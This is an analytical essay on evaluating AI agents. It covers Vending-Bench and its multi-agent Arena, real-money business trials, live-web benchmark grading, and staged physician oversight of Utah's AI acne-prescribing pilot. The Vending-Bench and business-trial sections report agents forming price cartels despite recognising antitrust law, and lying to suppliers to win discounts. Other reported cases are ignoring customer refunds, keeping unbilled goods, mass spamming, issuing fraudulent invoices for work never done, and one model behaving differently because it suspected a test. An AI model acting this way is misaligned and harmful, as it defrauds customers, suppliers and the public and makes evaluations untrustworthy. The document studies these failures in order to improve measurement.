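*Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking measures such as market share and retention as users gain experience with competing AI systems. Its demonstration uses models that answer factual questions, not agents that trade. At each step, five of ten simulated users each choose a model and ask it a question. A user becomes more likely to return to that model if the answer was correct and less likely if it was wrong. Six models compete for 100 steps, and a seventh joins for the next 100.

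The researchers compared each model's market share with a "fair" share, which is the model's benchmark score divided by the sum of all the models' scores. Qwen3 scored 60.2 and the sum was 208.5, so its fair share was 28.9%. The table shows four of the seven models. Qwen3 joined late in one scenario, and DeepSeek V3.2 joined late in the other.

| Model | Benchmark score | Fair share | Share of steps 101–200 when Qwen3 joined late | Share of steps 101–200 when DeepSeek joined late |
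|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 60.2 | 28.9% | 36.0% | 57.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 42.5 | 20.4% | 29.4% | 15.8% |
| Llama 3.3 | 27.7 | 13.3% | 5.6% | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 27.6 | 13.2% | 11.6% | 12.0% |

Joining early raised Qwen3's share by about 22 percentage points but did not raise DeepSeek's. An early start probably helps only a model that is good enough to keep the users who try it. But Llama and DeepSeek had almost identical benchmark scores, and DeepSeek ended with at least twice Llama's share in both scenarios. With only ten users, a few wrong answers at the beginning could cause a gap like that, so the simulation would have to be run many times to separate luck from quality.

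Kim and colleagues also measured market concentration by squaring each model's percentage share and adding the results. A monopoly would score 10,000. The index rose from 1,941 to 2,430 when Qwen3 joined and from 3,177 to 3,789 when DeepSeek joined. The extra competitors may not have caused these increases, because users' preferences were still strengthening and there was no run without a newcomer to show how far the index would have risen anyway.

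Market share also depends on how users choose, and the simulated users chose based only on whether answers were correct. If Magentic Marketplace scored businesses by market share, the business that replied fastest would often win.

### A simulated year with a vending machine

The first version of Vending-Bench tested whether a model could run a simple business for a long time. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or fell into long "meltdowns" from which they rarely recovered. These failures weren't clearly linked to when the model's context filled up, so a lack of memory probably wasn't the main cause.

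In Vending-Bench 2, the agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for its machine's location in San Francisco. It searches for suppliers, negotiates by email and moves the delivered goods from storage to the machine. Sales depend on price, weather, season and the day of the week. The run ends early if the agent misses the daily fee more than ten days in a row. A full year takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages.

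The second version also makes the agent's environment less reliable. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or offer one deal and deliver another. Deliveries can arrive late, a trusted supplier can go out of business, and unhappy customers can demand refunds at any time. The agent is told that only its bank balance at the end of the year counts, so unsold stock is worth nothing.

GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard in September 2026 with an average of $15,515 over five runs. Andon Labs reports that the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and get good prices by bargaining or finding better suppliers. But the benchmark has no control condition with reliable suppliers and punctual deliveries, so the scores don't show how much money the disruptions cost each agent.

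A model can score badly because it recognises the test. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), reported that Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth. The model remembered from the benchmark's paper that each product had fixed base sales and price sensitivity. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customer complaints were exam questions. It also placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices and bargained weakly. Its suspicions may not have caused its cautious buying, but they make the score a poor guide to how it would run a business it believed was real.

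### The Arena and its price agreements

In the Arena, each agent runs its own vending machine at the same location as its rivals. The agents can email each other, trade goods and send money, but each is scored on its own balance. According to *Andon Labs*, a profile of the company, the prompt for a run with Claude Mythos Preview added that only the most profitable agents would continue operating after a year and that the others would be shut down.

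Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed at running vending machines in July 2026. Human pseudonyms hid which model ran which machine, but not the fact that the rivals were AI agents. TechFeed gives final balances of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. Opus 5 averaged $11,182 when it ran a machine alone, a figure that some news reports wrongly gave as its result in this competition.

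The agents soon began to coordinate prices. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and then sold below it. Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six games. At one point it recognised that fixing prices could break the Sherman Act, a US competition law. It later proposed similar arrangements anyway, in which the agents would divide the products between them or set price floors.

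TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one. These counts are hard to compare without knowing how many truces each agent made, because an agent that makes more truces has more to break. Breaking a truce can also benefit customers. If two machines agree to charge $3 for a drink and one then charges $2, the rival loses sales, but customers pay less than they would have under the agreement.

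Other models behaved differently. In June, Claude Fable 5 played against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and was the only one of the three to start price collusion, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. It also planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so it could dictate that competitor's prices. By September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 5.5 had considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. These rejections are better evidence of restraint than an absence of cartels, because they show the model saw the opportunity.

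### What the final balance leaves out

The final balance is a poor measure of how an agent treats its customers. Over the six July games, Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds and GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. GPT-5.6 Sol's refunds averaged about $109 a game, roughly 1.5% of its final balance, and it still won. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that it could save money and tokens by ignoring refund requests, since it saw no clear penalty. A real shop that did this could face bad reviews, disputed card payments and customers who don't come back.

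Suppliers can lose out too. In one solo run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda. It told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, a discount it had been refused, and the new supplier matched the false price. On 1,000 cans, that lie would move $350 from the supplier to the agent and raise the agent's final balance as much as an honestly negotiated discount would.

Because models often misremember prices, Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context when it wrote the statement, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up. By this definition, GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model the company had seen lie to suppliers. The model also kept goods it had never been charged for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw.

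It is unclear whether dishonesty raises profits on Vending-Bench. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier models but earned less. However, Novak (2026), in *AI Will Make a Perfect CEO One Day*, reports that Anthropic had removed training that "focused on business skills and robustness against adversarial agents". Opus 4.8 may have earned less because it was more honest, negotiated worse or was easier for suppliers to exploit. GPT-6 Astra has the highest score on the September leaderboard, and Andon Labs reports that it never lied, so a model can do very well without lying.

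The simplest improvement would be to publish each run's balance alongside other results, such as unpaid refunds, the average price customers paid and the money gained through false statements. Magentic Marketplace already has a formula for customers' gains, and Vending-Bench records sellers' profits. Reporting both for the same market would show whether an agent created value or took it from someone else.

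### Why rank depends on the rivals

A small example shows how an agent's rank can change with its rivals. Suppose drinks cost $1 each to buy, and 100 customers a day choose whichever of two machines is cheaper, or split evenly if the prices are the same. Agent A always charges $3.00 and agent B always charges $1.80. We test each of them beside the same rival:

| Rival's price | A's daily profit | B's daily profit |
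|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | $100 | $80 |
| $1.80 | $0 | $40 |

Agent A does better if the rival keeps prices high, and agent B does better if the rival sells cheaply. Neither agent changes its behaviour, so a leaderboard based on only one rival would mislead readers about both.

The Arena results contain two possible examples of this effect. The table shows each model's average balance when it ran a machine alone and when it competed in the Arena. The first two models competed with Kimi K3 in July, and the last three competed with each other in September.

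| Model | Alone | In the Arena | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | about $7,000 | −37% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | about $7,400 | −23% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

Opus 5 earned more than GPT-5.6 Sol alone but less in competition, and the order of Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 also reversed. Both reversals could be due to chance. The September Arena had only four games, and Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 finished $164 apart. Opus 5's solo average of $11,182 has a margin of ±$2,094.

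Opus 5.5 finished the Arena with about $1,100 more than Opus 5 had in July, even though it earned less when it ran without competitors. It may be a better competitor, or it may have had easier rivals. To find out, Andon Labs could run both models against the same two opponents. A fixed panel of rivals, including one that always undercuts on price and one that always keeps its agreements, would make results comparable over time. Reporting the score against each rival separately would also show which opponents an agent does badly against.

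The choice of rivals affects measures of an agent's conduct as well as its profit. An agent that would join a cartel can't do so if all its rivals refuse, so a test of collusion needs at least one opponent that reliably proposes it.

### Project Vend and other real businesses

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same job with a real machine. They named Claude 3.7 Sonnet "Claudius", put it in charge of a small vending machine in Anthropic's office and told it to make a profit. According to Anthropic's account, quoted by Willison (2025) in *Project Vend*, people talked Claudius into discounts through Slack messages, and it gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. Its steepest loss came from buying many metal cubes and offering them for less than it had paid.

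The original Vending-Bench, published four months earlier, had correctly suggested that a model could manage each step of the work and still run the business badly. But Claudius lost more money by giving in to customers and selling goods below cost than through forgotten orders or misread deliveries. Andon Labs later drew on its experience with real machines when it added dishonest suppliers and refund demands to Vending-Bench 2, so those difficulties shouldn't count as predictions.

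Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000 in Vending-Bench 2, which led Futurism to describe it in February 2026 as a major improvement on Claudius. Besides the change of model, several other differences could have raised its profits. Opus 4.6 served simulated customers, while Claudius served office workers who tried to get tungsten for free. Opus 4.6 also had better tools for notes and reminders than the original benchmark provided, and its instructions stated exactly how it would be scored.

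To separate the effect of the newer model from that of the better tools, Andon Labs could run both models in the same simulation, each with the old tools and with the new ones. Suppose Claude 3.7 Sonnet made $1,000 with the old tools and $3,000 with the new ones, while Opus 4.6 made $5,000 and $8,000. The newer model would add $4,000 to $5,000, depending on the tools, and the better tools would add $2,000 to $3,000, depending on the model. Andon Labs would still need another trial in Anthropic's office to see how Opus 4.6 deals with the people there.

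Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that the office vending machine project has since expanded to AI-run stores and cafes. The expansion shows that Andon Labs thought the idea worth pursuing further, but it is weak evidence that the agents became better at business, because a company may open an experimental shop that it expects to lose money.

Recent tests with real money have gone much worse than the simulations. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents invent and run their own businesses, such as one that makes same-day funeral programmes. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business and no human help. All 15 lost money over 77 hours (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 per business, although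 it made no sales. It spent only $65 per business on advertising.

Most new businesses would struggle to make a profit in three days, so these losses don't prove that the agents would fail over a year. Over such a short period, ranking by profit mainly rewards spending little. The agents with real businesses also had to find people who wanted what they were selling, a skill that Vending-Bench barely tests because its simulated vending machine already has a location and a steady supply of potential customers.

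The rules also banned unsolicited messages, and an earlier experiment shows why that was useful. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gave each of seven models $300 and a computer and told them to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours they earned nothing and sent 2,797 spam emails. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and sent them advertising. When email providers blocked Qwen 3.8 for sending too much, it switched to invoices, billing strangers $12,431 for work it had never done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices immediately. If anyone had paid one, a score based only on profit would have counted the payment as a success.

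## EverydayBench: grading answers on a web that keeps changing

Vending-Bench simulates its suppliers and customers, so its designers control when they change. Test designers can't control changes on the real web, where a correct answer can become wrong before anyone grades it. Suppose a user asks for a backpack under $75, and on 1 November the agent recommends one that costs $72. Two weeks later the shop raises the price to $80. A grader who checks the price in December will mark the recommendation wrong, although it was correct when the agent made it. A grader who instead uses a stored answer key listing that backpack will still accept it in December, and will reject a different one that costs less than $75.

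Stored answers already cause problems in tests on live websites. *WebFovea* (2026) found that in 13 of 100 tasks, the reference answer either no longer matched the website or used a different definition from the site's. Another 16 sites were unreachable from the researchers' network. These two problems may account for more than half of the roughly 45 tasks the agent never completed.

*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 77 tasks in areas such as shopping, travel and research. It sets the criteria for success on each task before the agent starts, rather than storing a correct answer.

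### Fixed criteria and open answers

In one task, the agent recommends between one and three studio flats from public listings. One criterion is that it calculates the monthly and move-in costs correctly and keeps them within the user's limits. Another is that the rent and availability date appear on the property's own listing page. Many different flats could meet both. Tasks have 7.6 criteria on average, and the benchmark checks each criterion in one of three ways:

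- Ordinary code checks anything it can verify from the answer alone, such as arithmetic.
- A language model compares the agent's factual claims with the current versions of the pages it cited. If a page won't open, the claim counts as unverified, not false.
- A language model judges quality, such as whether a recommendation weighs the user's trade-offs, using written descriptions of poor, partial and full success.

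The judging model, GPT-5.4, receives the results of the other checks and scores each part of the work from 1 to 5. A run passes if the weighted average is at least 4.25 (85%) and no part scores below 3. A failed check doesn't automatically fail the run, so an answer can pass even if it makes a claim that the cited page doesn't support.

Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first place, each passing 42 of the 77 tasks (54.5%). The pass rate depends heavily on the pass mark. Opus 5.5 would pass 85.7% of tasks at a pass mark of 75% and 11.7% at 95%. The ranking of models changes much less, so the benchmark is better for comparing agents than for estimating how often their work is good enough to use.

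Checking the cited pages also catches answers that were already out of date when the model gave them. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote that a 2027 conference would be in Nashville, but the page it cited listed Seattle. Huang and colleagues attribute the error to the model reusing an earlier meeting's city without checking it against the page.

### Ageing answers and a stable test

Huang and colleagues ran two tests of how time affects scores:

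| Test | When the agents did the tasks | When the pages were checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old answers graded again | Day 0 | Day 0 | 68.98% |
| | Day 0 | Day 20 | 63.01% |
| | Day 0 | Day 30 | 61.42% |
| Fresh runs | Day 0 and again on day 30 | Soon after each run | No systematic fall, and three agents kept the same ranking |

Regrading old answers measures how quickly they go out of date. The answers stay the same, so the score can drop only if the web or the grading changes. In the backpack example, the recommendation is no longer supported once the price rises to $80.

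Fresh runs measure whether the benchmark gives similar results at different times. An agent that starts the backpack task on day 30 sees the new price and can choose another backpack. Its score should fall only if the task has become harder, for example because every suitable backpack now costs more than $75.

Inconsistent judging can't explain the 7.6-point fall in the first test, because when the judge graded one set of runs five times, the scores ranged only from 85.52% to 86.26%. But some of the fall could come from pages that no longer opened for the checker, even if the facts on them were still true. The researchers could check this by saving each page when they first grade it, then sorting the lost claims into those whose facts changed and those whose pages became unavailable. *LongSearchEval* (2026) already publishes excerpts from the pages its checker saw, and *WebFovea* recommends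 storing a dated screenshot with each reference answer.

The judge's verdicts on individual claims are less reliable than the average score. When Huang and colleagues changed a value, such as a price, in each of 120 supported claims, the judge caught 103 of the errors. It also no longer rated 14 of 120 unaltered claims as supported.

The evidence that the benchmark is stable is weaker than the evidence that answers go out of date. Three agents can finish in only six orders, so they would keep the same order by chance about one time in six. The gaps between their scores were also large compared with the changes between runs, so the result provides little evidence about agents with similar scores. On individual tasks, 299 of 342 pairwise orderings (87.4%) stayed the same.

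Thirty days is also a short time. Over several years, rents might rise until no studio meets a limit set in 2026, so fixed criteria can go out of date too, although more slowly than answers.

### A frozen copy or the live web?

A frozen copy of the web removes these problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes a benchmark that uses a system called RetroSearch to give agents pages from a saved snapshot of the internet. Two models tested a year apart see the same pages, so changes to the web can't explain a difference in their scores. Researchers can also repeat a run under the same conditions to check a surprising result.

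But a frozen copy becomes less like the live web over time. Finding last year's best backpack at last year's price doesn't help someone shopping today. Agents can also open only the saved pages, which may penalise those that search in unusual ways.

The live web stays current, but researchers have to deal with expired tasks and blocked websites, and how they do so can change scores considerably. On WebVoyager, a set of 643 live-web tasks, *RMSWeb* (2026) moved old booking dates into the future and dropped 55 tasks that this couldn't repair. *Back to Basics* (2026) dropped 107, including tasks that no agent could complete from the researchers' network. Its agent scored 60.3% on the full set and 69.2% on the remaining 536 tasks. Comparing the 69.2% with another agent's score on all 643 tasks would give this agent a 9-point advantage that came from removing tasks.

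*TimeWarp* (2026) argues that the live web is particularly unsuitable for measuring how well agents cope with change. Websites usually change slowly, so researchers would have to repeat the experiment over a long period. Meanwhile, the correct answers may change and CAPTCHAs may block the agents.

Using snapshots from several dates would avoid much of this difficulty. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) suggests testing the same agent on the live web, on a fixed snapshot and on snapshots from different dates. For the backpack task, researchers could save the shops' pages on 1 November and 1 December and run the agent several times on each copy, with the November runs as the control. Switching copies partway through a run would test whether the agent notices a price change, which neither of EverydayBench's time tests does.

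### Claw-Eval-Live: updating the tasks

A benchmark can also become outdated when the work people want from agents changes. MCPEvol-Bench keeps its tasks and changes the tools, while Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) plan to change the tasks in *Claw-Eval-Live*. They start with the 500 most popular skills on ClawHub, a marketplace for agent skills, and group them by kind of work. Each group's share of the total popularity guides how many tasks they draft for it. They chose 105 of 157 workable candidates for the first edition in April 2026.

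The "live" in Claw-Eval-Live refers to the choice of tasks, since agents work with simulated email, calendars and company records rather than live websites. Each published edition stays fixed, and the project's website, *Claw-Eval-Live* (2026), promises a new one every quarter. The website also estimates that workspace repair, such as fixing a broken program, makes up 27.4% of demand but only about 8% of the tasks in existing benchmarks.

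Downloads are a rough measure of demand, since people may download a skill and never use it. The first edition also doesn't closely match the estimated demand. Only 18 of its 105 tasks (17%) involve workspace repair, although the paper and the website may define the categories differently.

The mix of tasks affects the scores. Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model in April, passed all 18 repair tasks and 52 of the other 87, for a score of 66.7%. If repair tasks had made up 27.4% of the benchmark, the same success rates would have given it 70.8%. A new edition with a different mix of tasks could therefore change a model's score even if the model and the difficulty of each kind of task stayed the same. Publishing separate scores for each kind of task would let readers correct for this.

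The method of choosing tasks also builds part of the ranking into the benchmark. Li and colleagues ranked five models in a pilot and then used an optimisation program to favour tasks on which higher-ranked models scored at least as well as lower-ranked ones. The pilot's top four models finished in the same order on the final leaderboard. That agreement is weak evidence that the ranking is right, because tasks that contradicted it were less likely to be included. Choosing tasks with one group of models and ranking a different group would be a fairer test.

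### Comparing scores from different dates

The simplest way to compare agents on the live web is to run and grade them at the same time, as *RMSWeb* did with its models. *BrowserArena* compares agents head to head on tasks that users submit. To measure progress over time, researchers can run an old agent again beside the new one. Suppose agent A scores 60% in January and 54% in July, when a new agent, B, scores 62%. B is 8 points better than A on the July web, but comparing it with A's January score would show an improvement of only 2 points. Rerunning A works only if it is still available and its developer hasn't changed it.

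When a benchmark replaces some of its tasks, evaluators can use the tasks it keeps to compare agents tested on different editions. Suppose agent C scored 60% on the spring edition and agent D scored 66% on the autumn edition, with 30 tasks appearing in both. If each agent completed 18 of those 30, the autumn edition was probably easier, and D's higher score is not good evidence that it is the better agent. With only 30 common tasks, though, one task changes an agent's score on them by more than 3 percentage points.

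*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains that educational tests use the same idea. Their "anchors" are questions or test-takers that several versions of a test share. Anchors have to be reliable. A repeated shopping task is a poor anchor if prices have risen so much that the task is now harder, or if developers have trained their agents on tasks from an earlier edition. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) removes anchors whose difficulty it can't estimate reliably and gives more weight to those with more responses.

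Even good anchors may not allow a simple correction, such as adding 5 points to every old score. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compares seven models' results on two versions of a test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The test estimates a model's time horizon, which is roughly how long a person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with twice another's horizon on the old version had about 2.3 times its horizon on the new one, with a plausible range of 2.0 to 2.6, so the revision made the gaps between models look larger. Multiplying every old horizon by the same amount would not reproduce this change, because it would leave the ratio at 2.

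Costa estimates that detecting a 10% distortion of this kind would require testing about 23 to 31 models on both versions. Most maintainers probably won't retest that many for every edition, so they should at least state which scores readers can compare. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a translation benchmark, does this through its version numbers. Scores remain comparable after a small correction (from 1.0 to 1.0.1) and roughly comparable after a minor update (to 1.1), but not directly comparable after a major one (to 2.0). *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) promises to archive every earlier version of the benchmark and to check regularly, by hand, the web pages that its grading relies on. An archive of tasks and grading code lets researchers see what an old score measured, but they can't repeat the old test exactly unless someone also saved the web pages.

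## The Utah prescription pilot: checking an agent in stages after release

After release, an agent's mistakes affect real people, unlike its mistakes in a benchmark such as EverydayBench. Its overseers have to decide how much freedom to give it before they know how often it goes wrong. They can start with close supervision and relax it as evidence builds up. Utah is trying this with an AI that treats acne, in a one-year pilot that began on 5 October 2026. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) gives a starting price of $4.99 a month. The AI can issue initial prescriptions, while the state's earlier prescription pilots only renewed what a physician had already prescribed.

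The company, Nolla Health, has patients enter their medical details in an app and upload photos of their face in different lighting. The AI analyses the photos and chooses a treatment. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, patients then check in weekly, and those who don't improve move to a clinician.

The AI can choose only from approved topical treatments, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that "hard stops" block patients or pass them to a person if they are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or have severe acne.

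### Three stages

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) and the state's FAQ both describe three stages, but the details differ:

| Stage | ASCO AI in Oncology | State FAQ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients | Two independent physicians approve every prescription |
| 2 | The AI prescribes for 500 patients, and a physician reviews its decisions daily | Physicians review decisions weekly |
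| 3 | A physician reviews a sample every week | Physicians audit at least 10% of cases every month, plus every reported adverse event or disagreement |

The FAQ also requires the AI to agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and miss no hard stops "across hundreds of cases" before it moves to the second stage. This seems inconsistent with a first stage of 100 patients, unless many of them receive several prescriptions. The FAQ may describe the state's general model, and Nolla's terms may differ somewhat.

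### Patient, physician, company and state

The patient wants clearer skin soon, at a low price and without harm. The company wants subscribers and room to expand. Its chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that he hopes the service will eventually treat patients aged 13 and older. The state wants to shorten waiting times and find out whether its rules need changing, while keeping patients safe.

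Each prescription goes out under a physician's licence, so the overseeing physician has a reason to check carefully, even if this slows the company down. The wider profession has also objected to how Utah supervises such pilots. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about Doctronic, one of the renewal pilots. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The head of the American Medical Association told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk. Physicians may also have a financial reason to object, since they could lose business to these services, but their safety concerns may still be valid.

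Some of these interests conflict when the AI decides whether to pass a patient to a clinician, which may protect the patient but takes up the clinician's time. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by passing on fewer cases. But a company that pays its own clinicians would still save on their time, so the number of cases the AI passes on is worth checking.

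The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) settles other conflicts in advance, much as the written policy does in τ²-bench. Nolla may not sell patients' data or use its terms of service to avoid liability for medical harm. But Utah can waive only its own rules, and a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology asks whether the app is a medical device that needs federal review.

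Agreement with physicians measures only part of what these parties care about. A physician and the AI can agree on a cream that doesn't work, so a fuller evaluation would report patients' outcomes, waiting times and physicians' workload separately.

### What a clean stage would show

Suppose the first 100 prescriptions contain no errors. If each prescription has the same chance p of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of n correct prescriptions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

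(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n

For 100 clean cases the bound is 2.95%, and for 500 it is 0.60%. An error rate of 0.6% would still mean 60 wrong prescriptions among 10,000 patients. The calculation also assumes that physicians notice every error. If they notice only 80%, the bound for 100 clean cases rises to about 3.7%.

A physician who sees the same photos and answers as the AI may miss the same things. If a patient doesn't mention that she is pregnant, for example, neither the physician nor the AI can take it into account.

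The state lets the AI advance even if it and the physicians disagree in 5% of cases. With five disagreements in 100 cases, the true disagreement rate could be as high as about 10%. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in earlier real cases. If the true agreement rate were exactly 96%, the AI would have less than a 2% chance of completing 100 cases without a disagreement.

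Two physicians may choose different creams for the same patient, so disagreement doesn't always mean that the AI is wrong. In *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy therefore expects companies to publish how often the AI and its reviewers disagree, alongside how often human reviewers disagree with each other. If both figures are 4%, the AI is no more of an outlier than a typical physician. This comparison works best if the physicians decide before seeing the AI's choice, because otherwise they may go along with it.

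The state requires the AI to make no errors on hard stops, but most patients give it no reason to trigger one. If only 10 of the first 100 patients should have triggered a hard stop and the AI caught all 10, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is still 26%. To test hard stops properly, the company would need to add many invented patients who should trigger them.

The same problem arises when a pilot covers several kinds of treatment. Doctronic could originally advance after 250 renewals in total, but the state later required 250 in each group of medications. A clean record of 250 cases gives a bound of 1.2%, but if those cases were spread evenly over five groups, the bound for each group would be 5.8%.

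### When the patients or the model change

These bounds apply to later patients only if conditions stay the same. For example, the AI might be wrong about 0.2% of ordinary acne patients and 10% of patients with another condition that looks like acne. If 1% of early patients have the other condition, the overall error rate is about 0.3%, and the AI has a 22% chance of getting through 500 cases without an error. If a new advertising campaign then raises the share of patients with the other condition to 10%, the same AI's error rate rises to about 1.2%, twice the bound from the error-free stage.

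Changing the model creates a more basic problem, because the 500 clean cases came from the old one. The new model may be better on average and still make mistakes the old one never made. According to the state's FAQ, a critical system failure, data breach or severe adverse event returns a pilot to full physician review. The FAQ doesn't list a model update as a trigger, but repeating at least part of the first stage after an update would be sensible.

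Sampling in the third stage can catch some of these changes. Suppose the AI issues 200 prescriptions a week and physicians check 20 of them. If the error rate rises to 5%, the physicians have a 64% chance of finding at least one error in the first week and about a 95% chance within three weeks. At a 1% error rate, the chance is 18% in the first week, and it takes about 15 weeks to reach 95%.

If a share p of the AI's prescriptions are wrong, physicians need to check roughly 3/p prescriptions to have a 95% chance of finding an error. If they check 10% of prescriptions, the AI will have issued about 30/p by then, and about 30 of those will be wrong in both cases. Checking 20% would halve that number to 15.

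Random sampling is good at finding common errors but poor at finding rare ones. Finding one error also doesn't prove that the error rate has risen, so overseers need continuous statistical alarms. Patients' weekly check-ins and the review of every adverse event can help catch rare errors that cause noticeable harm. They are less useful when a wrong treatment merely fails to work, because the patient may assume that the acne is stubborn. Physicians could also check more cases of kinds that were uncommon in the earlier stages.

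### Shadow running

In shadow running, a new version of an agent receives live cases and records what it would do, while the current version or a person continues to act. Nolla could use this to test a new model without putting patients at risk. Both models would receive the same cases, so any difference between their choices couldn't be due to one having easier cases. Utah's first stage differs slightly because the patient receives the AI's prescription if the physician approves it.

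Shadow running works well for evaluating a single decision, but less well for its consequences. If the current model prescribes azelaic acid (a₁) and the shadow model would have chosen tretinoin (a₂), next week's photo shows skin treated with azelaic acid. In the notation used earlier, the record contains outcomes from P(s′ | s, a₁), but we need outcomes from P(s′ | s, a₂) to evaluate the shadow model's choice.

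The problem is worse when other parties react. Suppose a shadow agent would offer $10,500 for a used car, while the current agent offers $11,000. The seller responds only to the $11,000 offer, so we can't tell from the record whether the lower one would have succeeded or ended the negotiation. A shadow booking agent might reserve five tables and cancel four, but it never actually makes these bookings, so restaurants have no reason to respond by demanding deposits. The agent could look harmless in shadow running and still cause trouble after release.

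### Limited release and interference

In a limited release, the new version acts for a small, randomly chosen share of users. Other parties can now react to it, and a failure would harm fewer people than in a full release. Developers can compare those users with everyone else.

This comparison assumes that one user's version doesn't affect another user's result. When it does, statisticians call the effect interference. As an example, take 100 people who want a restaurant table on Friday, when only 50 tables are free. Everyone uses the same booking agent, so each person has a 50% chance. A new version is slightly faster and always books first:

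| Release | New version's users who get a table | Old version's users who get a table |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the new version | – | 50 of 100 |
| 10 people have it | 10 of 10 | 40 of 90 |
| Everyone has it | 50 of 100 | – |

The first ten users of the new version gain only by taking tables from the others. During the limited release, the success rate is 100% for these ten users and 44% for the others, an apparent improvement of 56 percentage points. Once everyone has the new version, users are no better off than before.

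Interference can also make a new system look less useful than it is. Fadul argues that treating routine acne by app would free dermatologists to deal with problems such as melanoma. Suppose patients wait 40 days for a dermatologist, but only 30 once many acne patients use the app, and the app treats its users in one day. Comparing app users with patients who still see a dermatologist would show a 29-day advantage for the app. This understates the benefit, because app users wait 39 days less than before and the other patients wait 10 days less.

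The Utah pilot has no randomly chosen comparison group at any stage. The state asks for an annual report on benefits such as better access and fewer emergency visits, but without a comparison group, it will be hard to tell whether the app caused any improvement.

### Randomising by group or by period

One remedy is to randomise whole groups that have little effect on each other. A restaurant-booking company could give the new version to everyone in ten cities and the old version to everyone in ten others. Users of the new version would then compete mainly with each other, and the comparison would show that they get no more tables overall. Utah could offer the app in randomly chosen counties and compare waiting times there with those in the other counties, counting all patients, including those who never use the app.

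Randomising by group requires much more data, because people in the same city share restaurants, weather and local events, so their results are correlated. If each group has m people and the correlation between their results is ρ, the effective sample size shrinks by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 cities, 1,000 users in each and a correlation of only 0.01, the 20,000 users provide about as much information as 1,820 independent ones. Some interference remains if people travel between cities or restaurant chains set one policy for all their branches.

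The other remedy is to randomise by time. Everyone in a city uses the new version in some weeks and the old one in others, in random order. Each city is compared with itself, so lasting differences between cities don't distort the result. But effects can carry over from one period to the next. A restaurant that introduces deposits during a week with the new version may keep them when the old version returns, making the old version look worse.

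Leaving a gap between periods helps if the effects fade quickly, but it wouldn't help much with acne treatments, which can take weeks to work. Short periods also miss slow reactions, such as restaurants changing how many tables they offer online. Longer periods can catch these, but they leave fewer periods to compare.

### Obstacles that practitioners report

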